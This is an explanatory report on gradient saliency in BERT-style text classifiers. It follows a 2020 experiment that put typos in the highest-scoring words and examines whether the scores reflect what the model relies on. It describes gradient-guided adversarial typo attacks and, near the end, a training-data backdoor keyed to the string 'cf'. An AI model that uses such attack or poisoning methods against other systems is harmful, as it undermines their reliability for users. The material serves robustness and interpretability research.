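# Gradient saliency under targeted typos: what a collapse in accuracy shows about the words a text classifier relies on

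## How a text classifier reads a sentence and how gradients score its words

Gradient saliency is a family of methods for ranking the words of a text by how much they matter to the output of a neural network, such as a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. For each word, the method computes how steeply the output changes with the numbers that represent that word inside the network, and a steeper slope gives the word a higher score. Researchers use these scores to explain single predictions and to choose which words to damage. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put typos in the highest-scoring words of film reviews, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 92.9% to about 53%. This drop may mean that the scores had found the words the classifier relied on, depending on what the scores measure.

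### From a sentence to a loss

The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example review "the movie is fascinating". The classifier reading this review could be a version of BERT, the language model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT first learns general patterns of language by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. Developers then add one output layer and train the whole model further on labelled examples for a particular task, here film reviews.

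BERT first splits the review into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word becomes several. Sun and colleagues show, for example, that "adversarial" becomes "ad", "vers", "aria" and "l". BERT also adds a special classification token at the start that doesn't represent a word. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes this token as the point where information from the rest of the sentence collects.

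Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In the smaller standard version of BERT the list has 768 numbers (two will do for the examples below). Twelve layers of computation follow, and in each of them every token's list takes in information from the others, so that the numbers for "movie" come to depend on "fascinating" too. Only the final list for the classification token, $h$, goes on to the output layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives that last step as

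$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The product $Wh + b$ contains one raw score per class, known as a logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

Suppose the classifier gives the review a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The probability of "positive" is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^0)$, or about 0.88. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. It is about 0.13 if the review is positive, and about 2.13 if the reviewer was being sarcastic and the correct label is "negative".

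### Three scores for a word

Training adjusts the model's weights by following the derivative of the loss. Gradient saliency uses the same machinery, but it keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. For a token with embedding $e$, the gradient is

$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Suppose that for some token $g = (3, 4)$ and $e = (1, -1)$. Raising the first number of the embedding by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.04.

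The gradient norm is the length of this list of slopes:

$$\lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

The norm gives the largest shift in the output that a tiny nudge of fixed size could cause. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a class of such scores. Here a nudge of length 0.01 in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.05. The norm would also be 5 for a gradient of $(-3, -4)$. Because it has no sign, it cannot separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it. It also leaves out the embedding's own numbers.

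Gradient-times-input does. It is the dot product of the two lists:

$$g \cdot e = 3 \times 1 + 4 \times (-1) = -1$$

Leave-one-out does without derivatives altogether. It removes the token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$L(x \text{ without the token}) - L(x)$$

A word can be erased by setting its embedding to zero, replacing it with a mask token, or deleting it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied such erasure to sentiment classifiers and found that some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "skip" in the compliment "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The drawback of erasure is that a sentence of $n$ words needs $n + 1$ runs of the model, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, whereas one forward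 and one backward pass yield the gradients for every token.

The norm and gradient-times-input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) with two investments whose combined value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000, so gradient-times-input ranks the first higher. Bastings and Filippova would call the slope a measure of *sensitivity* and keep the word *saliency* for scores like gradient-times-input. This report follows the looser common usage and calls both "gradient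 saliency."

Papers also differ in which quantity they take the gradient of. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that most earlier work used the score of the top predicted class, and compares that choice with the loss under the correct label, which Sun and colleagues used for their typos. A word that supports the class gets a positive gradient-times-input value with the class score and a negative one with the loss.

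When there are only two classes, the gradient norms of the loss and of the gap between the two logits rank the tokens in a sentence in the same order. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the loss equals $-(1 - p)$ times the gradient of the logit gap, and that factor is the same for every token in the sentence. In the review above, where $p$ is 0.88, the loss gradients are only 0.12 times as long as those of the gap. Because this factor depends on $p$, the choice between the two affects comparisons of scores across sentences.

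### Where the scores came from

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to deep networks for images, crediting a similar technique from 2010. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, with the derivatives as its weights. They scored each pixel by the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels.

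Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) soon adapted the method to text. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, they scored each word in film reviews by the dot product of its gradient and its embedding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, plotted the absolute derivative for every number in every word's embedding, and Bastings and Filippova trace the use of gradients as explanations in language processing to that work. Gradients are still used to score words in newer networks. *Jacobian Scopes* uses gradient norms as scores for LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, which generate text instead of sorting it into classes.

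### Small nudges and whole words

All of these gradient scores rest on the first-order approximation. If the embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + g \cdot \delta$$

This formula connects gradient-times-input with leave-one-out. Setting the embedding to zero moves it by $\delta = -e$, so the predicted change in loss is $-g \cdot e$. For the token above, that is $+1$. Removing the token should raise the loss by about 1, so the token supports the correct label. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient-times-input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

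The same formula estimates the change in loss from replacing one token with another, where $\delta$ is the new embedding minus the old one. If the replacement for our token has the embedding $(-1, 2)$, then $\delta = (-2, 3)$ and the estimated rise in loss is $3 \times (-2) + 4 \times 3 = 6$. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) used a similar estimate to find the letter changes that would most increase a classifier's loss.

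But the approximation is reliable only near the starting point, and $(-2, 3)$ is not a small move. The loss curves away from its tangent even in the last step of the computation. In the film review, the gap between the logits is 2 and the loss is 0.127. If the gap narrows to 1.9, the straight-line estimate is 0.139, which is right to three decimal places. If a different word pushes the gap to $-2$, the estimate is 0.60, but the true loss is 2.13. The twelve layers beneath the output layer add more curvature.

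The problem is hard to avoid with words, because a word can't be changed part of the way from "good" to "bad". Changing even one letter can move a word's numbers a long way. In a network that builds each word's numbers from its letters, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that "loral", a misspelling of "local", landed closest to "moral" and "coral". In BERT the problem starts earlier, because a typo can change how the word is split into tokens. Sun and colleagues give the example of "inspird", a misspelling of "inspire", which is split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". When one token becomes three, there is no single $\delta$ to put into the formula.

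How much this matters depends on how nonlinear the model is. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient-times-input, a version of leave-one-out that removes one input at a time, and several related methods agree completely only if the model behaves linearly. They found one text classifier that was nearly linear, a very shallow network trained on film reviews, in which each word contributed to the output more or less regardless of context. For deeper networks, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky called the linear assumption "overly strong", although two of them had worked on the 2015 paper that relied on it. Integrated gradients, a popular fix, averages the gradient over many points between an empty input and the real one.

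### From pieces to words

Gradients give scores for tokens, but people want scores for words. There is no agreed rule for combining the scores when a word is split into several tokens. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them, which suits its method because those scores are designed to be added. *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, for instance over the three tokens of "ailments". A third option is to take the maximum, so that one high-scoring token gives the whole word a high score.

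Whether a word's score is the sum, maximum or average of its pieces' gradient norms can change which word ranks highest. Suppose a word has three pieces with norms of 5, 1 and 0, and its neighbour is a single token with a norm of 4. The split word ranks above its neighbour by sum (6) or maximum (5), but below it by average (2).

Sun and colleagues found the token with the largest norm and put the typo in the word containing it, which amounts to scoring each word by its maximum token norm. For "uninformative" words, they looked for the token with the smallest norm. The made-up word above, whose tokens have norms of 5 and 0, could therefore qualify as both informative and uninformative.

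### Reliance, fragility and faithfulness

In the 2015 paper, Li and colleagues computed their saliency scores for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For one of their models, a simple recurrent network (an older design that processes words one after another), nearly all the saliency fell on "the plot is interesting" and none on "I hate the movie". Yet the network labelled the sentence very negative. When given only "though the plot is interesting", it labelled it positive with high confidence.

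The network therefore relied on the first clause, since nothing else in the sentence could have led to the negative prediction. Here, a network relies on a word or phrase if the information in it helps determine the prediction. The gradient scores missed this, so they were not faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A heat map with "hate" highlighted in red would look convincing whatever the network was doing. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any short summary of a large network will be wrong about some inputs, and one counterexample (such as this sentence) shows only that a method is imperfect.

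A prediction is fragile at a word if corrupting that word easily changes the prediction, for whatever reason. For example, a typo in "plot" might break it into odd pieces that happen to push the output to "positive". The prediction would then be fragile at "plot", even if the network had not used the word for anything. A likely real example comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose classifier labelled a news item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, the South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled it science and technology with 95% confidence. It seems unlikely that the classifier had relied on "mood" to label the story world news.

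A model may also rely on a phrase rather than a single word. If the review said "the movie is not fascinating", the evidence would lie in the phrase "not fascinating". Giving each word its own score assumes that words contribute separately. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind heat maps but don't endorse it.

### Chance accuracy and the majority class

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from guessing without looking at the input. It is 50% for two equally common classes and 25% for the four equally common news categories in the data that Ebrahimi and colleagues used.

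The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of giving every example the most common label. If 60% of the reviews in a test set are positive, answering "positive" every time scores 60%, while flipping a coin scores about 50%. When the two classes are balanced, both methods score about 50%, so accuracy alone does not show whether a classifier is always giving the same answer or guessing at random.

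## The 2020 experiment that put typos in BERT's highest-scoring words

Sun and colleagues wanted to know how typing errors affect BERT. They used gradients to choose which words to misspell, not to test gradient saliency itself. They thought earlier attacks on text classifiers had produced odd-looking text that a person would easily recognise, so they allowed only errors that a typist might plausibly make.

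They called their work the first systematic study of how BERT handles naturally occurring noise. But Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, had already attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with misspellings, including slips to a neighbouring key, on the same collection of film reviews. Their attack used no gradients. It tried every permitted one-character edit until one changed the prediction, so their result is a useful comparison for a method that picks one word and edits only that word.

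### The algorithm

The procedure starts with a sentence, its true label and a budget $K$, the largest number of typos allowed. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the current sentence into tokens and compute the gradient of the loss, under the true label, for each one.
2. Find the token with the largest gradient norm (for max-grad typos) or the smallest (for min-grad typos), and trace it back to its word. For random typos, pick any word.
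3. List plausible keyboard typos for that word.
4. Try each typo in the sentence and run the classifier. If the prediction is now wrong, stop.
5. If no typo does the job, keep the one with the highest score and begin the next round with the damaged sentence.

After $K$ rounds without a wrong prediction, the sentence counts as a survivor.

Because the gradients are recomputed in every round, the second typo goes where the gradient is largest after the first. Under the stopping rule, a sentence that the classifier gets wrong after one typo still counts as an error at $K = 10$, even if a second typo would have corrected the prediction. Accuracy can therefore only fall or stay level as $K$ grows. It measures the share of sentences that the classifier gets right after every typo tried so far, which is a stricter test than accuracy on ordinary misspelt text.

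The typos came in six kinds:

- insertion of a character or space ("oh!" becomes "ooh!")
- deletion of a character ("school" becomes "schol")
- a swap of two adjacent characters
- a mistype, in which the finger hits the wrong key ("oh" becomes "0h", with a zero)
- a confusion based on sound ("egg" becomes "agg")
- a common misspelling from a list on Wikipedia

When Sun and colleagues tested each kind of typo separately, mistypes did the most damage and insertions the least. They attributed this to how BERT splits words into tokens. "applee" is still tokenized much like "apple", while "0wn" and "9wn" are rare strings.

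Sun and colleagues' pseudocode departs from these steps in several places. It runs the classifier on the sentence as it was before the new typo. It never updates the best score, so any typo that scores above the starting value of −1 replaces the previous one. It also doesn't define the score. Keeping the highest score makes sense if the score is the probability of a wrong label, but if it is the classifier's confidence in its current answer, the program would keep the least harmful typo on the list. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would also overwrite the word with its first typo, and then could not find the original word to replace it with the second.

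These are probably mistakes in the write-up, not the experiment, but they make it hard to tell how many typos the real program tried for each word. That matters because a program that tries twenty typos will find a damaging one more often than a program that tries one.

### Results on film reviews

The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labeled sentences from film reviews. Sun and colleagues used the two-class version (positive and negative), which has 6,920 training sentences and 872 development sentences. They used the smaller standard version of BERT and report its accuracy on the development sentences. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five random seeds.

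| Typos allowed ($K$) | Max-grad | Random | Min-grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 ± 0.8 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 ± 0.4 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 89.0 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 56.8 ± 0.5 | 85.7 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 84.9 |
| 8 | 53.0 | 47.1 ± 0.3 | 84.4 |
| 9 | 53.0 | 42.2 ± 0.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 ± 1.4 | 83.9 |

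At 92.9% accuracy, the classifier got about 810 of the 872 sentences right. One max-grad typo per sentence turned about 208 of those into errors, compared with about 59 for one random typo and about 10 for one min-grad typo. Even ten min-grad typos lowered accuracy by only 9.0 points, well under half the drop from a single max-grad typo. Sun and colleagues concluded that the gradient norm is "a strong indicator" of which words are informative for the task.

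Choosing the word with the largest gradient is much better than chance at finding a weak spot, but it misses many. When Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted single edit, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. Their attack therefore succeeded on about half of the reviews the classifier had right, while one max-grad typo succeeded on about a quarter. Pruthi and colleagues also worked under tighter restrictions, leaving alone the first and last letters of each word, all words of fewer than four letters, and very common words. The two teams trained their classifiers somewhat differently and used different lists of typos, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that in many sentences where one typo could change the prediction, the word with the largest gradient was the wrong one to edit.

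With max-grad typos, accuracy falls sharply at first and then levels off. The first typo lowers it by 23.9 points, the second by 6.7, the third by 4.8 and the fourth by 3.4. The next six together lower it by 1.1, with no change from $K = 7$ to $K = 10$. Random typos lower accuracy much more steadily, by between 3 and 8 points each. At $K = 7$ they become more damaging than max-grad typos, leaving accuracy at 51.6% compared with 53.0%. That gap is small, though nearly three times the spread between seeds, and it grows to almost 14 points by $K = 10$.

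Sun and colleagues note that the max-grad curve levels off near 50%, which is chance accuracy, while the random curve falls well below that. They say the max-grad curve flattens because "the current most informative words already contain typos", so further rounds leave the sentence unchanged. They recommend combining the max-grad and random strategies to attack BERT deliberately.

Sun and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the first max-grad drop. Their text gives it as 22.6 points, which fits the 70.3% accuracy they list for BERT when comparing it with other models, but not the 69.0% in their main results. The two accuracies differ by about 11 correctly classified sentences, and the other BERT scores agree in both places, so the discrepancy matters little.

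### Results on question answering

The results differed on the second task. Sun and colleagues used SQuAD v1.1, a set of questions about short passages, where the model has to pick out the part of the passage that answers each question. They put typos only in the questions. They scored the answers by exact match, which is the share that agree completely with a reference answer, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. They stopped after a single typo because the scores had already fallen so much.

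| Typo | Sentiment accuracy | Answers, exact match | Answers, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| One min-grad | 91.7 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| One random | 86.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| One max-grad | 69.0 | 23.6 | 45.9 |

The three conditions rank in the same order in both tasks. But a max-grad typo did about twenty times as much damage as a min-grad typo in sentiment analysis, and only about one and a half times as much in question answering. A typo in the question word with the smallest gradient norm still cut exact match nearly in half.

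If damage measured reliance directly, the model would have to rely heavily even on its lowest-scoring word. This is plausible because questions are short, and a small word such as "who" or "when" can settle what kind of answer to look for. A typo anywhere in a question could also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. The scores are compatible with both explanations. Either way, words with small gradient norms were not safe to damage in questions, though they nearly were in film reviews.

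Part of the difference may come from how the two tasks are scored. A sentiment classifier can give only one wrong answer, but a question-answering model can pick many wrong stretches of text from a passage. Under exact match, an answer that is one word too long counts as entirely wrong. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and a min-grad typo lowered it by 20.6 points, compared with 38.6 for exact match.

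Other researchers have found much smaller losses. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), describes a 2021 study in which artificial noise lowered the F1 of four question-answering models, including BERT, by 6.1 to 11.7 points. Sun and colleagues' random typo lowered F1 by 27.7 points. The two studies used different kinds of noise, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but such a wide gap would be easier to understand if Sun and colleagues chose only the word at random, and not the typo itself.

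### The same typos on other models

Sun and colleagues also tested two recurrent networks on their max-grad typos, which were chosen with BERT's gradients. Both networks used GloVe, an older set of embeddings in which each word has one fixed list of numbers, and one added embeddings for short runs of characters. The plain GloVe model's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% with one typo and 75.8% with five. The model with character information fell from 85.7% to 79.8% and then 76.4%. Five typos lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%.

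The typos did carry over, but with about a quarter of the effect. This weakens the idea that the words with the highest gradients were simply the ones that express the sentiment. A network that looks up whole words should become much less accurate when a typo hides the one word that gives a review its tone. Pruthi and colleagues found that one misspelling, chosen specifically to fool a word-level network, lowered its accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%. Much of the harm to BERT therefore seems to have been specific to BERT.

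Two features of the test weaken that inference. The search for damaging typos ran only on BERT, so the typos were not tuned against the other models. And if the program stopped as soon as BERT made an error, many sentences in the $K = 5$ set contained only one typo. Sun and colleagues also report the GloVe models' results only for max-grad typos, not for random or min-grad ones, so we can't tell whether the words with the largest gradients in BERT mattered more than average to the other models.

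Sun and colleagues took the results as a sign that character information makes a model more robust. The evidence for this is weak. Five typos lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for the plain GloVe model and by 9.3 points for the model with character information, and that gap amounts to about three sentences.

### Ten human readers

To test whether people notice the typos that harm BERT, Sun and colleagues showed ten people 100 of the sentences for three seconds each. The readers noticed errors least often in the max-grad set, whose typos harmed BERT most. With one typo allowed, they spotted an error in an average of 15.9 sentences in the max-grad set, 19.8 in the min-grad set and 20.0 in the random set. With five allowed, the averages were 18.8, 41.3 and 45.6.

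Sun and colleagues suggest that min-grad typos often fall in very common words such as "the" and "it", which people know so well that they easily notice an error. Their example is "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which looks strange to a reader but did not change BERT's prediction.

The stopping rule may also account for some of this. BERT fails early on many max-grad sentences, which then receive no more typos. The accuracies in the main results imply that, at $K = 5$, a sentence BERT originally got right would contain at most about 3.6 typos on average in the max-grad set and up to about 4.9 in the min-grad set. This limit could help explain why readers spotted hardly more errors in the max-grad set at $K = 5$ than at $K = 1$. The difference between the sets is too small to explain why readers noticed more than twice as many errors in the min-grad set, so the choice of words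 probably matters too.

A reader can also notice a typo without losing the meaning. Pruthi and colleagues checked for this and found that 48 of 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier still conveyed the original sentiment to human readers. Sun and colleagues made no such check, and they allowed many more typos. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that sentences in the two-class treebank have 19 words on average and 53 at most. Ten typos in ten different words would spoil more than half of an average sentence. A person might not be able to recover the sentiment either, so it's less clear that a wrong answer from BERT reflects a flaw in the model.

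### How random the random typos were

Sun and colleagues don't say how the program chose a typo for a randomly picked word, and this affects what the comparison between max-grad and random typos shows. They describe one algorithm with three ways of picking the word, which suggests that the program searched through the possible typos in all three cases. If so, the results isolate the effect of the choice of word. But the pseudocode mentions only the largest and smallest gradient norms, so the program might have picked both the word and its typo at random in the third case. Max-grad typos would then have benefited from both the choice of word and a search for the most damaging way to misspell it.

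The results favour the first reading. Random typos lowered accuracy to 39.3%, whereas a classifier that was only growing more confused by noise should end up nearer to 50%. The random-typo test probably also counted a sentence as lost after any single failure, though that would be true even if the program tried only one typo per round.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, used a similar method on chat models and specified their random baseline. In each round, their program took the words with the largest gradients, sampled a batch of typos for them, and kept the typo that pushed the model most towards the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." For the baseline, they chose the word, letter and typo at random, with no search. Four of the program's edits lowered the average score of Mistral-7B, a small open model,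 by 11.9 points over three sets of reasoning problems, while four random edits lowered it by 2.6. That gap combines the effects of the gradients and the search, and search may also explain some of the gap that Sun and colleagues found.

### Typos in newer models

Sun and colleagues tested one small model from 2018, mostly on short sentences. Later models handle typos better, although they are not immune.

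Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, ran a test similar to the max-grad condition but without the search. They gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. Then they inserted one random letter or digit into the token with the largest gradient. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 86% for Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to 93% with 9 billion and to 95% with 27 billion. Accuracy started at 100% because they kept only definitions that each model had answered correctly and with high confidence, which probably makes the models look more robust than they are. The larger models also had an advantage because Tsuji and colleagues took the gradients from the smallest model in each family. The typo therefore went into the word that mattered most to the 2-billion model,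 which may not have been the word that mattered most to the larger models.

Two other teams placed typos without using gradients. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing errors on the keyboards of twelve languages, and used it to test 18 open models. The effect varied widely with the task. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models did about as well as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On school mathematics problems, their scores fell from about 40% to about 27% when the rate rose to seven in ten, even though the program left the numbers unchanged. Models also did better with these realistic errors than with cruder ones that ignored the keyboard, perhaps because their training text contained many real typos.

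*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on seven kinds of task in French. Changing a letter to a neighbouring one on the keyboard in about 10% of the words lowered the models' accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. In the 2020 experiment, 10% of an average-length film review would be about two words, and two random typos lowered BERT's accuracy by 12.3 points. Some of that difference must reflect better models, but the gap exaggerates the improvement because Yu and colleagues ran each model on one fixed set of edits, with no search and no stopping at the first error.

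## The case that gradient scores find the words a model relies on

In the 2020 experiment, max-grad typos reduced BERT's accuracy far more than min-grad typos, as anyone who trusts gradient scores would have predicted. The gradient is computed by differentiating through every layer and weight of the classifier, so it doesn't depend on a person's idea of which words ought to matter or on a second model to explain the first. Computing it also takes little time. Liu and colleagues, who score tokens in language models by gradient norms, timed the backward pass for one example at 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

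### What the gradient predicts about a typo

The first-order estimate of a typo's effect, $g \cdot \delta$, can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|L(e + \delta) - L(e)| \le \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

apart from an error that shrinks quickly as $\delta$ gets smaller. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) derives this bound for the logits of a language model, and the same steps work for the loss.

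Suppose two words have gradient norms of 5 and 0.5, and a typo moves either word's embedding a distance of 0.1. The typo can change the loss by at most 0.5 in the first word and 0.05 in the second. A small norm therefore rules out serious damage from any typo the program picks, while a large norm only makes such damage possible. This fits the small drops in accuracy from min-grad typos in film reviews.

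A typo will rarely push the embedding in the worst possible direction. If the direction is random, the typical change in loss is the maximum divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 1/28 of the maximum for BERT's 768 dimensions. That fraction is the same for every word, so typos in words with larger gradient norms should still do more damage on average. Trying many typos and keeping the worst, as Sun and colleagues seem to have done, brings the damage closer to the maximum. Gradient-times-input is less suited to predicting this damage because it estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero, and a typo may move the embedding somewhere else.

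If a model ignored a word completely, its output would be the same whatever embedding stood in that position, so the gradient there would be zero. A large gradient therefore shows that the output depends on the word's embedding, at least near its current value. Liu and colleagues go further and treat local sensitivity as "a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance", provided that removing the top-scoring tokens harms the model's performance as expected.

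The argument's weak point is that gradients describe the effect of small changes, while typos change the input a lot. In question answering, even min-grad typos, which target the words with the smallest gradient norms, hurt performance substantially. Either the smallest norms in a question are not that small, or the typos moved the input well outside the region where the linear estimate holds. Researchers can't determine from the mathematics alone how often this happens in practice. To find out, they need a model whose important words they already know.

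### Planting a rule in the training data

The best direct evidence comes from Bastings and colleagues, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They trained models on data with a planted rule. First, they added a few special tokens to the vocabulary, such as "#0" and "#1", which did not appear in the original texts. They then copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and labelled each copy by the rule, regardless of the text's meaning. A glowing review containing "#0" could be labelled negative. The copies made the training set 20% larger.

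They used three kinds of rule:

- **Single token.** "#0" anywhere in the text means class 0, and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" fix the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also inserted single special tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a model could not treat one of these tokens alone as a signal.

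Next they checked that the models had learned the rule. BERT classified at least 99.7% of new planted examples correctly in every version of the test, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. Because the rule set the labels independently of the ordinary words, a model could get nearly everything right only by using the planted tokens. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples fell by an average of 0.6 points at most.

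Finally, they ranked the tokens in each planted example by several scores and checked whether the planted ones came first. Their main measure was precision, the share of the top places that planted tokens filled. They counted only the first place for the single-token rule and the first two for the others.

### Results for BERT and an older network

Bastings and colleagues tested each rule on three collections: the short film reviews that Sun and colleagues used (SST-2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They compared BERT with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The column headed "average" gives the results of averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length.

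| Texts and rule | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, gradient-times-input | BERT, average | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
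| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine datasets. Its lowest precision was 0.87, on long reviews where a random ranking would score 0.01. LIME, a popular method that takes much more computation, masks random sets of words in up to 3,000 copies of a text and fits a linear model to the results. It matched the gradient norm on single tokens but did worse on the two-token rules, where its precision was only 0.59 to 0.88. These results are directly relevant to the 2020 experiment because it used the same size of BERT, the same short reviews and the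 same kind of score.

Averaging fails because positive and negative slopes cancel. A gradient of $(3, -4)$ has a length of 5 but an average of −0.5. The choice between length and average may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported in 2021 that gradients ranked a planted token first in only 12–13% of short reviews, and Bastings and colleagues attribute the low figure to averaging.

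The sign of the score may also partly explain why gradient-times-input does poorly. In an ordered pair, "#1" followed by "#0" means class 1, but "#0" by itself might still push towards class 0. A signed score would then put "#0" near the bottom of the list, although the rule can't work without it. On the long reviews with a two-token rule, finding both planted tokens meant going further down BERT's gradient-times-input ranking than down a random one. The sign doesn't explain the precision of 0.29 for a single token in short reviews, where there is no second token to push towards the other class.

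The LSTM results are the main reason not to generalise. With two-token rules, the gradient norm's precision fell to about 0.5, which is what a score gets if it finds only one of the two tokens. Gradient-times-input did better than the norm on most of the LSTM datasets, largely reversing their ranking on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each token's numbers past a layer and add them to that layer's output. They didn't test this explanation, and all of their results come from a single training run per model.

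The test also covered only texts where the rule applied, so a score that ranked the special tokens first everywhere, even where they had no effect on the label, would have done just as well. The norm may have ranked these tokens highly because they were new to the model. The other scores' poor results show that the tokens were not easy for every method to find, but they don't rule this out.

### From planted rules to natural evidence

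One objection is that real reviews don't contain a token like "#0" that determines the label by itself. They express opinions through many words, some of which contradict each other. A score might pick out such a token and still be useless for ordinary sentences.

Bastings and colleagues reply that models do learn simple rules from real data. Classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another rely too heavily on negation, and toxicity classifiers react to words for social groups. BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it includes a rating such as "3 out of 10". These ratings are also why the planted rules included context and order, since "3" alone is weak evidence of whether a review is negative. Even perfect scores could hardly reveal a more abstract rule, such as one about grammar, by highlighting words.

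This is a good defence of gradient scores for finding shortcuts, which is what Bastings and colleagues wanted them for, but a weaker defence of the claim that the scores find whatever a model relies on. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts might give different results and that scores for separate words can't show how the words interact.

Backdoor attacks fall between planted rules and natural language. An attacker adds a rare string to training examples so that it later controls the model's output. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack that added the string "cf" to short film reviews in BERT's training data. The attack worked every time, and a score that combined gradients with attention weights (which control how much each token draws on the others) singled out the string. This result resembles the single-token test, though the attention weights may explain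 part of the score's success.

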